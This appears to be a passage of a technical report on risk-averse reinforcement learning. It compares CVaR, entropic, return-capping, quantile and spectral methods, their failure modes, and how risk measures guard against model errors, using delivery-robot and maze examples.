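Patel and colleagues' expectile algorithm, which adjusts a policy after complete runs, is a policy-gradient method. Such methods give the policy adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, and change θ so that runs with good returns become more likely, rather than deriving the policy from learned values. They suit static risk measures because both work with the return of a whole run.

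### From the average to the tail

The ordinary policy gradient is

∇E[G] = E[ (G − b) · S ], where S = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

S is summed over the steps of a run, and moving θ in this direction makes that run's actions more likely. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out and the agent doesn't need to know them. The baseline b can be any constant, since it changes only the noise in the estimate. If b is the average return, the update makes runs with above-average returns more likely and the others less likely.

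Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the counterpart for CVaR. Let f(g) be the probability density of the return g, and let ν be the value at risk at level α, which marks the edge of the tail. The tail always contains probability α:

∫ f(g) dg = α, over all g ≤ ν.

When θ changes, f and ν both change but the total does not, so

∫ ∇f dg + f(ν) ∇ν = 0.

CVaR is (1/α) ∫ g f(g) dg over the same range, and its gradient is

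(1/α) [ ∫ g ∇f dg + ν f(ν) ∇ν ].

Substituting the first equation into the second removes ∇ν, which would be hard to estimate:

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (g − ν) ∇f dg = E[ (G − ν) · S | G ≤ ν ].

To use this formula, the agent runs its policy N times, sorts the returns, takes the one at position αN as the estimate of ν, and averages (G − ν) · S over the runs with returns at or below it. With 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, the agent averages over 50 runs and uses the other 950 only to help locate ν.

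Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes the fast route with probability p = 0.5, and α is 0.1. A batch of 1,000 runs contains about 500 safe runs, 475 clean fast runs and 25 crashes. The worst 100 runs are the 25 crashes and 75 of the safe runs, so ν is 8. The safe runs have G − ν = 0 and contribute nothing to the update. The update therefore comes entirely from the 25 crashes, each of which falls 28 short of ν and makes the fast route less likely.

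Unlike b, the baseline ν is required, because applying the ordinary gradient to the worst hundred runs can move the policy in the wrong direction. If we subtract 100 from every return, the better route stays the same, but the 75 safe runs now have returns of −92 and the 25 crashes have returns of −120. Without a baseline, the safe runs push the policy away from the safe route harder in total than the crashes push it away from the fast one (6,900 against 3,000), so the update moves the robot towards the fast route.

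Tamar and colleagues proved that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and that training converges to a local optimum if returns vary continuously and the batches keep growing, even very slowly. They tested the method on Tetris with α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, and changed the scoring so that clearing several lines at once earned disproportionately more points. The resulting policy scored lower on average than an ordinarily trained one but had a better lower tail. It was less likely to build deep wells, the narrow gaps that score well when a long piece fills them but otherwise raise the stack. Methods that maximise the average return subject to a limit on CVaR can use the same gradient.

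A local optimum may be a poor policy. In the robot example, CVaR at α = 0.1 falls from 8 to −5.26 as p rises from 0 to 0.947, then climbs to −5 at p = 1. Beyond 0.947, crashes and safe runs together make up less than a tenth of all runs, so the edge of the tail jumps from 8 to 10. A safe run is then 2 below the edge, while a fast run is 1.5 below it on average, so the gradient favours the fast route. A robot that has already learned the fast route from ordinary training therefore stays on it, although the safe route's CVaR is 13 points higher. The fast route is a poor local optimum at every α between 0.05 and 0.75, and above 0.75 it is the better choice.

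### Weighting runs by the exponential of their return

The entropic measure uses every run but weights them very unequally. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, give its gradient, which for returns and a negative β reads

∇ρ_β(G) = E[ (1/β) · exp(β(G − ρ_β(G))) · S ].

All the weights are negative, and the worst runs have the most negative ones. Each update therefore pushes the policy away from the actions it just took, most strongly from those in the worst runs.

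As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary gradient with the average return as its baseline. Nass and colleagues conclude that the risk-sensitive gradient is automatically less noisy than an ordinary one without a baseline, and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) argues that exponential criteria lessen the need for baselines. Both claims look too optimistic for small β. At β = −0.01 and p = 0.5, the robot's clean runs have a weight of −98, its safe runs −100 and its crashes −132. Most of each weight is the same constant, which adds noise but no information. Subtracting a further baseline removes this constant, as Nass and colleagues also suggest.

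As β becomes more negative, a single run can dominate the update. A crash has 20 times the weight of a clean run at β = −0.1, and 3.3 million times at β = −0.5. With p = 0.5 and batches of 20 runs, 60 per cent of batches contain no crash. The worst runs in those batches are the safe ones, which return 8 instead of 10, so the update usually moves the robot towards the fast route. In the other batches, the crashes alone determine the update. The gradient is correct on average only because the less frequent steps away from the fast route are large enough to outweigh the small steps towards it.

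Risk-averse training also reduces exploration, because exploring makes returns vary. Nass and colleagues studied a toy problem in which the agent draws its settings from a bell curve whose width determines how much it explores. Risk-averse updates always narrowed the curve, so an agent may settle on a policy before it has tried enough alternatives.

Granados and Pacheco (2026) address the numerical problems in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. Their actor-critic method trains a critic alongside an actor, the network that chooses actions, so the agent can learn from single steps without waiting for a run to end. But a critic that stores exponentials produces the same extreme numbers as the exponential version of Q-learning. In a small grid with a cliff, the agent could no longer reach its goal at β = −10, even with a lookup table. With a neural network on cart-pole, a simple balancing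 task, the agent learned the optimal policy at only one of four values of β.

Granados and Pacheco's critic outputs the logarithm of the exponential value, and they rescale and clip its updates within each batch. Their deterministic actor outputs one action per state, and its updates move that action in the direction that raises the critic's entropic value, which requires no exponential weight. With the new critic, the agent solved cart-pole at all four settings.

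Another balancing task pays 1 point per step, plus random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on one side of the track. At β = −1, this noise is equivalent to a penalty of half a point per step, and the trained agent avoided that side. The agent trained at β = 1 preferred the noisy side. An earlier entropic actor-critic learned poor policies at both settings.

Granados and Pacheco also tested their method on three simulated robots, where it performed about as well as a mean-variance method, and better on the most complex robot. This evidence is weaker because two of the robots can score highly while wandering near the starting point, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy is avoiding risk. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) left out both robots for this reason. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their measures may not stabilise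 training in every setting and that β still needs tuning for each task.

### How CVaR training fails

The most predictable problem is noise, because with 400 runs per update and α = 0.01, the gradient is computed from only four runs. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that drawing all runs from the tail would reduce the gradient's variance by a factor of at least 1/α, or 100 here. During training, this noise shows up as a CVaR estimate that jumps between updates and as final policies that differ between random seeds.

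In a second kind of failure, training appears stable. Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate it in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is on duty in 20 per cent of runs and deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The expected deduction is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the best average return. But in the worst twentieth of runs on that path, the deduction averages about 76 points, so at α = 0.05 the best policy takes a longer path around the guard.

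Early in training, most runs reach neither the target nor the guard, and each of these runs returns exactly −32. At one point in standard CVaR training, as many as 90 per cent of runs ended this way. The edge of the tail, ν, is then also −32, so the difference between the return and the edge, G − ν, is zero for every run in the tail and the gradient vanishes. The policy stops changing while its returns are still poor. An engineer who checks only whether the curves are steady could mistake this for convergence.

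Only an unlucky-looking estimate of ν could restart learning, and that hardly ever happens. If a fraction b of runs ties for the worst return and b is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(b − α)²).

With 400 runs per update, α = 0.05 and b = 0.25, the chance over a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound because they estimate ν more accurately.

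Greenberg and colleagues call the underlying problem *blindness to success*. Their agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of those runs was ever among the worst 5 per cent, so the agent never learned from them. The worst runs could not make up for this because G − ν is never positive in the tail, so the update can discourage what went wrong without directly encouraging what went right. An engineer can detect the problem by recording the share of successful runs among those used in the update and checking whether it stays at zero while the full batch contains plenty of successes.

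Some later papers use the phrase for CVaR's disregard of good outcomes in general. This disregard is part of the objective and would remain even with perfect training. In the maze, by contrast, the long path has the best CVaR, but the training method fails to find it.

### Relaxing the risk level and seeking out danger

Greenberg and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part is a schedule that lowers the risk level steadily from 1, where the tail includes every run, to the target α over the first 80 per cent of training. At the start, successful runs therefore contribute to the update, and the tail can't be flat.

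The second part is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns and produces them more often. To correct for this oversampling, each run is weighted by the true probability of its conditions divided by the probability used in sampling. If a simulator raised the delivery robot's crash rate from 5 to 25 per cent, each crash would have a weight of 0.2 and each clean run a weight of 1.27. The average update would stay the same, but a batch would contain five times as many crashes. A fifth of each batch still comes from the true distribution of conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy improves.

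In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when it trained with both the sampler and the schedule. It remained blind to success with the sampler alone, and it learned the short path with the schedule alone, much as the robot stays on the fast route after ordinary training.

Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler with preserving risk aversion while the schedule is still lenient. However, exact weights would cancel the sampler's effect on the average update, so some of the caution may come from their decision to keep all weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability. If the sampler raised the robot's crash rate from 5 to 50 per cent, the correct weight for a crash would be 1/10, but the lower limit would raise it to 1/5. Crashes would then count as if they happened about 9.5 per cent of the time, which is enough to make even a risk-neutral robot take the safe route.

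In a driving game, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds. The leader braked hard in about 4 per cent of runs. At α = 0.01, the full method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent, kept a safer distance and avoided the rare collisions. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training, even when measured by CVaR. In a third task, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. Standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times, while the full method normally kept five and added more when demand surged.

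The main limitation is that someone must know which training conditions to vary and be able to control them. This is easy in a simulator with a setting for how often the leader brakes, but much harder with a real robot or when nobody has thought of the relevant danger.

### Capping good returns instead of discarding them

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every run but cut its return down to a cap C, then maximise the average:

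E[min(G, C)].

If C equals the value at risk of the policy with the best CVaR, any policy that maximises the average of min(G, C) also maximises CVaR. This follows from the formula that defines CVaR through a trial cut-off z, because min(G, z) equals z minus the shortfall of G below z.

For the delivery robot at α = 0.1, the correct cap is 8. The safe route then scores 8 and the fast route 6.6, as they did with a target of 8 in the two-delivery example. The update now also includes clean runs, where the fast route gains no extra score to offset its crashes. If the cap is above 9.47, the fast route scores higher than the safe one.

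Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so after each batch the algorithm moves the cap C part of the way towards the current policy's value at risk. This update can reproduce the earlier trap. If the robot already takes the fast route every time, its value at risk is 10, the cap rises to 10, and the capped average becomes the plain average. To prevent a flat tail, Mead and colleagues also set a minimum for the cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

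Mead and colleagues made the guarded maze harder by penalising every step, without the previous limit of 32, and trained each method with six seeds at α = 0.05. Return capping found the long path with all six seeds, while the plain CVaR gradient never reached the target. They also built a stronger baseline by applying PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, to the worst runs only. This found the long path twice and the short path once, and failed to reach the target three times. In a road-navigation task, it performed about as well as return capping in six of eight attempts but failed in the other two. They left those two attempts out of their main graph and included them in an appendix.

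The theoretically correct cap wasn't always the best for learning. With this cap as the minimum in the mazes, the agent tended to settle on the short path, which is easier to discover. A lower minimum initially made the agent indifferent to path length, giving it time to find the long path.

One lunar-landing experiment gave landings on the right a random bonus with a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. The CVaR of this bonus at α = 0.2 is about −70. Return capping learned to land well on the left, but only with a minimum cap taken from the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, and training that policy took 400,000 extra steps.

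### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage's 2026 method starts from the fact that CVaR is the average of value at risk over all levels from 0 to α. They maximise

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(G) + ω · (average of VaR_u(G) for u between 0 and α).

The two terms are equal, so ω doesn't change the objective. It changes how the agent estimates the gradient, because the second term lets the agent learn from every run. Passing a risk level from one step to the next can correctly optimise value at risk, but not CVaR.

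The agent trains a network that predicts the quantiles of the future return in each state. At the start of a run, it draws a level u between 0 and α, then updates the level after every reward based on the return still needed. In the simplest version, an action receives a credit of u if the outcome reaches the predicted u-quantile, and a penalty of 1 − u if it doesn't. At u = 0.1, a success gives +0.1 and a failure gives −0.9. Successful runs therefore reinforce the actions that led to them, which the CVaR gradient can't do. The credit doesn't depend on how bad a failure is, but the CVaR term does.

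Luo and Delage compared several methods using only 20 runs per update and ten seeds. In a maze with a randomly rewarded square on the short path and α = 0.1, the CVaR gradient used only the two worst runs in each update and learned nothing useful. Return capping reached high returns but didn't take the safe path with every seed. The combined method learned to take the safe path quickly and consistently. In a lunar-landing game with noisy rewards on the right, the combined method was the only one that ended up landing on the left almost every time, and it had the best CVaR at α = 0.2.

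The comparison is somewhat unfair to return capping, because Luo and Delage ran it without PPO's limit on policy changes, whereas Mead and colleagues had combined it with PPO. It is unknown whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. If ω shrinks to zero during training, the method has the same guarantee as the CVaR gradient, which covers only local optima.

Luo and Delage also give the policy only the current state as input. This makes learning simpler but rules out plans that depend on earlier rewards, such as the best plan for two deliveries. Mead and colleagues add the running return to the state.

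### Critics that learn the whole distribution

A distributional critic estimates many quantiles of the return for each state and action. For the quantile at level τ, each new outcome above the estimate raises it by an amount proportional to τ, and each outcome below lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − τ. The estimate settles where a fraction τ of outcomes fall below it. The critic learns from both good and bad outcomes, one step at a time, and can reuse old data.

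Given these distributions, one way to act cautiously is to choose, in each state, the action whose return has the best CVaR. Dabney and colleagues proposed this rule in 2018, and many later methods adopted it. Lim and Malik showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that it can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. Two small examples based on theirs, with α = 0.2 and no discounting, show why.

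In the first example, an agent has up to two tries at a task. Each try succeeds with probability 0.7, and a success earns 1 and ends the run. After one failure, the agent can try again or take a guaranteed 0.05. A second try fails 30 per cent of the time, which is more than α = 0.2, so its CVaR is 0 and the agent takes the 0.05. Over whole runs, 30 per cent then return 0.05, so the static CVaR is 0.05. If the agent always tried again, only 9 per cent of runs would return nothing, and the static CVaR would be (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1)/0.2 = 0.55.

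In the second example, the agent chooses only once, at the start, between a guaranteed 0.05 and the two tries. The critic estimates a 9 per cent chance of earning nothing, so the agent chooses the tries, which is the best choice under static CVaR. Nested CVaR assigns a value of 0 to the second try and therefore to the first, so it ranks the guaranteed 0.05 higher. The rule departs from static CVaR in the first example and from nested CVaR in the second because the critic combines returns over the rest of the run by ordinary probability, while the agent applies CVaR anew at each decision.

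In Lim and Malik's fix, the agent tracks a moving threshold, s. At the start, it picks the action with the best CVaR and sets s to the α-quantile of that action's return. After each reward, it updates s in the same way as the remaining target in the running-return method, then picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below s. In the first example, a critic that has learned the right distribution gives s = 1. After a failure, the average shortfall is 0.3 for trying again and 0.95 for accepting 0.05, so the agent tries again.

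The fix needs less memory and computation than the full running-return method because the critic keeps a single distribution for each state and action instead of one for every threshold. This simplification is justified only if some optimal policy depends on the state alone. If one does, and the thresholds meet further conditions, the new update leaves the correct distribution unchanged. Lim and Malik left open whether training reaches that distribution from any starting point.

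Training with thresholds estimated from the current policy may leave that policy unchanged. Suppose the critic's estimates in the first example are already based on the agent accepting 0.05 after a failure. The 0.2-quantile is then 0.05, so the threshold starts at 0.05. Accepting meets this threshold exactly and trying again might fall short of it, so the agent keeps accepting.

The fix mostly helped in experiments. Lim and Malik trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options, using simulated prices fitted to ten large US companies over 2005–2015. On real prices from 2016–2019, agents using the new rule had a better CVaR than those using the usual rule, especially at low α. After 30 million steps of the Atari game Asterix, the usual rule gave a lower average and a lower CVaR than risk-neutral training, while the new rule gave the best CVaR. However, Luo and Delage left the method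 out of their comparison because it had performed poorly in an earlier study.

### Actor-critics for spectral risk measures

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, extend the distributional approach beyond CVaR. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles of the return,

ρ(G) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(G) du,

where the weights φ(u) never increase with u and average 1. CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to quantiles below α and nothing to the rest. A mixture that puts weight 0.2 on the mean and 0.8 on CVaR at α = 0.2 gives the quantiles in the tail a weight of 4.2 and the others 0.2, so a point lost in the tail counts 21 times as much as a point gained above it.

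The algorithm uses the critic's current estimate of the return distribution to construct a concave function h, whose slope at each return is the weight of the corresponding quantile. It then trains the actor to maximise the average of h(G) over returns G, with the running return and accumulated discount added to the state. The new policy changes the return distribution, so the algorithm constructs h again and repeats the process.

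For problems with finitely many states and actions, Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never decreases and that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. As with the other methods, the policy at that point may not be the best one. For example, when α = 0.1 and the delivery robot always takes the fast route, the function h for CVaR bends at 10, and the fast route remains the better choice under h.

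Their tests scale scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, and average them over five seeds. In a simulator of HIV treatment, where the effect of the drugs varies randomly, the new objective combined with TD3 scored 100 on average and 54 on CVaR at α = 0.1. A rival method that applied its risk measure at each step scored 88 and 31. Part of that gap may come from the underlying algorithms, since the rival method wasn't based on TD3. The comparison is cleaner for a simulated walking robot, because both versions use TD3. The robot received random penalties for leaning too far, and the spectral objective raised the average from 82 to 97 and the CVaR at α = 0.2 from 67 to 94. The objective made little difference on a hopping robot.

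The method can also learn from recorded data, which is useful where experiments are dangerous or expensive, but the results are less consistent. The spectral objective raised the walking robot's CVaR from 70 to 82 but lowered the hopping robot's from 57 to 43. Moghimi and Ku suspect that the estimates of the lowest quantiles, which matter most to the objective, are too noisy because they are based on few recorded outcomes. In a portfolio task tested on later market data, training purely on CVaR raised the CVaR score from 1 to 33, but the standard deviation between seeds was 41, so a single training run could give a result far from the average.

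### The methods side by side

In the table, "new runs" means the agent must collect fresh runs with its current policy, and "single steps" means it can also reuse older data.

| Method | Objective | Data needed | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR gradient (Tamar and colleagues) | Static CVaR | New runs, with only the worst fraction α entering the update | Local optimum, if returns are continuous and batches grow | Flat tail stops learning; good strategies never enter the update |
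| Entropic gradient (Nass and colleagues) | Static entropic measure | New runs, all used | Exact formula for the gradient | One bad run dominates; exploration shrinks |
| Entropic actor-critic (Granados and Pacheco) | Entropic measure | Single steps | Each small update improves the policy, for lookup tables | Unstable at extreme β |
| Risk schedule and sampler (Greenberg and colleagues) | Static CVaR | New runs under conditions the designer controls | Same as the CVaR gradient | Sampler misses the relevant danger |
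| Return capping (Mead and colleagues) | Static CVaR | New runs, all used | Correct if the cap is the best policy's value at risk | Cap too high, giving a risk-neutral policy |
| CVaR and quantile gradients (Luo and Delage) | Static CVaR | New runs, all used | Same as the CVaR gradient if ω shrinks to zero | Quantile part may not converge |
| Distributional critic, best CVaR at each step | Neither static nor nested CVaR | Single steps | None for either objective | Too cautious or too bold, depending on the task |
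| Distributional critic with a moving threshold (Lim and Malik) | Static CVaR | Single steps, with the threshold recorded | Right solution reproduces itself, if an optimal policy needs only the state | Settles on a wrong threshold |
| Spectral actor-critic (Moghimi and Ku) | Static spectral measure | Single steps, with the running return recorded | Objective never decreases, in finite problems | Noisy lower quantiles, especially with recorded data |

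## Working out which model errors a risk-averse policy withstands

Every method in the table learns from a model, either a simulator or a set of records, and no model is exactly right. A robot trained with a crash rate of 5 per cent may later work in a yard where the rate is 8 per cent. Risk-averse training offers some protection against such errors, even if the designer intended it only to guard against bad luck. For several risk measures, a formula gives the amount of protection.

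### CVaR as the average under a worse model

The earlier description of CVaR as a worst average over reweighted distributions gives the first of these formulas. An imaginary opponent changes the probability of each outcome from p to q, and the ratio q/p, the outcome's likelihood ratio, can be at most 1/α. The lowest average return that the opponent can produce is CVaR:

CVaR_α(G) = min over q of E_q[G], where q ≤ p/α for every outcome.

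The proof uses the trial cut-off z from the earlier formula for CVaR. For any z and any permitted q,

E_q[G] ≥ z − E_q[max(z − G, 0)] ≥ z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)].

The first step holds because a return is never lower than z minus its shortfall below z. The second holds because q is at most p/α. With the best choice of z, the right-hand side is CVaR, so the opponent can't push the average any lower. The opponent reaches this bound by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α, starting from the lowest return, until the new probabilities add up to 1. These outcomes are exactly the worst fraction α of the original distribution, and their average is CVaR by definition.

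For the delivery robot at α = 0.1, the opponent can raise the crash probability from 0.05 to 0.5. The other half of the runs are clean, so the fast route averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. This equals its average over the worst tenth of runs when the crash rate is 5 per cent. The fast route therefore averages at least −5 at any crash rate up to 50 per cent.

Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule at κ = 0.9 multiplies the odds of a crash by 19. It leads to the same altered model as CVaR here, but not at other crash rates. If the crash rate in training were 1 per cent, the opponent could raise it to 10 per cent under CVaR and 16 per cent under the expectile. If it were 20 per cent, the opponent could raise it to 100 per cent under CVaR, but to at most 83 per cent under the expectile.

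Godbout and Durand describe 1/α as a perturbation budget. Like the expectile's odds factor, this budget can't cover an event that never happens in training, and an attacker can exploit that gap. A designer who anticipates such an event can add it to the simulator at a low rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, α = 0.1 covers actual rates up to one in a hundred.

### Spreading the budget over a run

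In a run with several steps, the opponent can interfere more than once. Let δₜ be the factor by which it changes the probability of the transition at step t. Chow and colleagues showed that the static CVaR of the total cost equals the worst expected cost when

δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α

on every possible run. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of these factors is the likelihood ratio of the whole run, and the single-decision result applies. At α = 0.1 the opponent can use a factor of 10 once, about 3.2 twice, or 1.26 ten times.

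The proof assumes that the opponent can produce any reweighting of complete runs, a condition the statement leaves out. This requires an opponent that remembers the run so far, but in the paper's notation each factor depends only on the time and the latest transition. Suppose each of three independent steps adds a loss of 1 with probability 0.1. The static CVaR at α = 0.1 is then a loss of 1.29, which an opponent without memory can't quite reach. The guarantee still holds for such an opponent, but it is slightly pessimistic.

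*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proves that minimising nested CVaR is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected cost when an opponent can raise any transition probability by a factor of up to 1/α at every step, regardless of earlier changes. The best action in every state is therefore the same under both objectives. The proof works backwards from the last step and replaces each CVaR with its worst-case average. It assumes that the state and action fix the cost of a step; if costs are random, the agent must apply CVaR to them as well.

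Osogami also notes that using CVaR with a single α is crude. A small α lets the opponent remove good outcomes altogether, while a large one may hardly raise the probability of bad ones. Weighted mixtures of CVaR with different values of α avoid both problems.

The company planning 10,000 deliveries shows how much the difference between the two budgets matters. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 values the fast route at roughly 83,800 in total, compared with 80,000 for the safe route, so the company chooses the fast route. If the true crash rate is 10 per cent, double the rate in training, the fast route's average total falls to 70,000. The budget of ten does not cover this error, because the error affects every delivery and compounds over the run. A run with 1,000 crashes is more than 10⁸⁹ times as likely at the true rate as at the training rate. A crash rate of just 5.4 per cent is enough to bring the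 average down to 83,800.

Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 allows for the crash rate doubling on every delivery. It values each fast delivery at 7, which is the true average if the crash rate is 10 per cent, so the company chooses the safe route. The severity of nested risk over long runs is the right response to a model error that recurs at every step, although it looked like a defect when the probabilities were known.

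The modeller must also choose how strong to make the opponent. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a weak opponent misses changes the agent could really meet, while one that is too strong makes the agent prepare for situations that will never occur. They also ask whether the opponent should fix its probabilities once, change them over time, or react to the history of the run. If it has a separate limit for each state and action, as in Osogami's result, the same step-by-step calculation is correct in all three cases. If the limits tie several actions together, the cases can differ, because an agent facing a fixed opponent may be able to learn from experience what that opponent is doing. For example, a wet floor might raise the crash rate on both of the robot's routes, so the robot could learn something about one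 route from a few trips on the other.

### A penalty instead of a limit

The entropic measure puts no hard limit on the opponent but charges it for every change. The charge is based on relative entropy,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p),

which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the altered model. It is zero if the opponent changes nothing. For a negative β,

ρ_β(G) = min over q of { E_q[G] + (1/|β|) KL(q‖p) }.

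To see why, let q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability by exp(βG) and then rescales so that the total is 1. Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every q,

E_q[G] + (1/|β|) KL(q‖p) = ρ_β(G) + (1/|β|) KL(q‖q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero when q = q*, so q* is the opponent's best choice.

On the robot's fast route at β = −0.1, the opponent's best crash rate is 51 per cent. The average return there is −5.4, the opponent pays 8.7 in penalties, and the sum is the familiar 3.3. This value isn't a floor on the average in the way that CVaR is, since the penalty has to come off first:

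average under the true model ≥ ρ_β(G) − (1/|β|) KL(true model‖training model).

| True crash rate | True average of the fast route | Floor from CVaR at α = 0.1 | Floor from the entropic measure at β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | −5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 7 | −5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 1 | −5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | −5 | −5 | −5.0 |
| 80% | −14 | none | −15.8 |

The entropic floor is higher for small errors and doesn't disappear at any particular crash rate, but it does disappear if the true model allows something that the training model ruled out, because the relative entropy is then infinite. Osogami's paper prints the penalty's coefficient in its version of the formula as the risk parameter instead of its reciprocal. Read literally, that would make the opponent weaker as the agent becomes more risk-averse.

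Relative entropy adds up over the steps of a run, so without discounting, the penalty in the entropic guarantee grows each time a model error recurs. For the company's 10,000 fast deliveries at a true crash rate of 10 per cent, the penalty is about 2,100 and the guaranteed floor is about 31,000. The true average of 70,000 is well above that floor, whereas it was below the figure guaranteed under static CVaR. CVaR was the more sensible choice for this company when the crash rate was known, but the entropic measure, which rules out the fast route, looks much better if the rate may be wrong.

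*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* uses the same relationship to bound the chance of a bad run. If no return exceeds R_max and the relative entropy between the true and training distributions of runs is at most ε, then

P(G ≤ ξ) ≤ (R_max − ρ_β(G) + ε/|β|) / (R_max − ξ).

Every term on the right except ε can come from training, so a designer can calculate the bound before deployment. But the bound is loose. For the fast route at β = −0.1, with a true crash rate of 10 per cent, it only limits crashes to at most 23 per cent of runs.

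Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, bring hard limits and penalties together in one theorem. On the risk-sensitive side, the agent applies a risk measure to the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(s′)) }.

On the robust side, it maximises its average return while an opponent changes the transition probabilities from P to P̂ and pays a penalty D(P̂, P) at each step. The two problems have the same values and the same best policy if

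D(P̂, P) = max over V of { ρ(V) − E_P̂[V] }.

This penalty is just large enough to stop the opponent from pushing the average plus the penalty below the risk measure. For CVaR, it is zero within the limit of 1/α and infinite beyond it. For the entropic measure, it is relative entropy divided by |β|.

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a convex risk measure, which rules out a variance penalty. It also requires a plain average over the agent's own random choices. Older formulations treat those choices as risk too, so the opponent's options generally depend on the policy, which makes the robust problem harder to interpret. Because the theorem applies the risk measure at every step, it does not cover the static risk of a discounted return.

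Learning such a policy from recorded data may be expensive. The amount of data in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee contains the factor

(exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / |β|)²,

which is smallest when |β| equals 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, changing β from −0.01 to −0.1 multiplies the amount by about 650,000. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the problem is really that hard or whether a better proof would remove the exponential.

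*Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems* (Shao, Gupta and Haskell, 2022) gives conditions under which a small model error can't make a policy's value collapse, for nested coherent risk measures. Roughly, the costs, the transition probabilities, the available actions and the risk measure must all change smoothly with the model's parameters. Under stronger conditions, the paper also limits how fast the value can change. The parameters include the designer's risk preferences, which are another source of error because they are hard to specify precisely.

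### From an estimated error to a risk level

These results let a designer derive the risk level from evidence about the model. The designer estimates how wrong the model could be, expresses the error as a likelihood ratio, and sets α to one divided by that ratio. For a single delivery, the two sets of trial runs from the start of the report give very different levels:

| Evidence | Highest plausible crash rate | Likelihood ratio | Matching α | Value of the fast route | Choice |
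|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, 5 crashes | 11.3% | 2.26 | 0.44 | 6.6 | safe |
| 10,000 runs, 500 crashes | 5.5% | 1.1 | 0.91 | 8.35 | fast |

Used this way, α moves towards 1 as data accumulate, so the robot becomes less cautious as its uncertainty falls. If α instead expressed an aversion to bad luck, more data would be no reason to change it.

For the expectile, the designer compares odds instead of probabilities. A rise from 5 to 11.3 per cent multiplies the odds of a crash by 2.42, so κ = 0.41. For the entropic measure, the opponent's best choice multiplies the odds by exp(30|β|), where 30 is the difference between the two returns, so β is about −0.03. The entropic value is then 7.7 rather than 6.6, because it includes the penalty. This is still below 8, but in a closer case the two measures could lead to different choices.

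If the same error recurs over several steps, the designer should keep α = 0.44 and use a nested measure. Covering ten deliveries with static CVaR would require a budget of 2.26¹⁰, or about 3,500, which means an α of about 0.0003. Almost no training runs would fall in a tail that thin, so the gradients would again be noisy.

CVaR at α = 0.1 protects against either the worst tenth of outcomes under a correct model or a lower average under a wrong one, but not both at once. Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a single framework for variable costs and modelling errors, and one number does have both interpretations, but a designer who wants both protections needs a smaller α. Suppose the designer wants a CVaR at 0.1 that holds even if any outcome could be up to 2.26 times as likely as the model predicts. The two factors multiply, so training needs α = 0.1/2.26, or about 0.044. The fast route's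 value then drops from −5 to −20, which is correct because crashes that are 2.26 times as likely would occur in 11.3 per cent of runs and so make up the entire worst tenth.

In larger problems, the likelihood ratio is the least reliable part of the procedure, because nobody can list every transition and the ratio matters most for rare failures, which have the fewest records. Comparing how often each kind of failure occurs in the simulator and in use gives a rough estimate of the ratio. If a failure occurs in use but never in the simulator, the simulator needs to be changed, because no value of α will cover that failure.

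### Tests in altered environments

Experiments show that risk-averse policies can withstand changes in their environment, but the best-known experiments don't test the budget itself. Chow and colleagues trained a robot to cross a large grid with 80 obstacles, using one risk-neutral policy and one based on CVaR at α = 0.11. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and had a 5 per cent chance of going in a random direction. A collision carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. The researchers then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability one half. Over 400 runs on these maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy five times. The risk-averse policy's penalty on successful runs was about 4 per cent higher (18.9 against 18.1).

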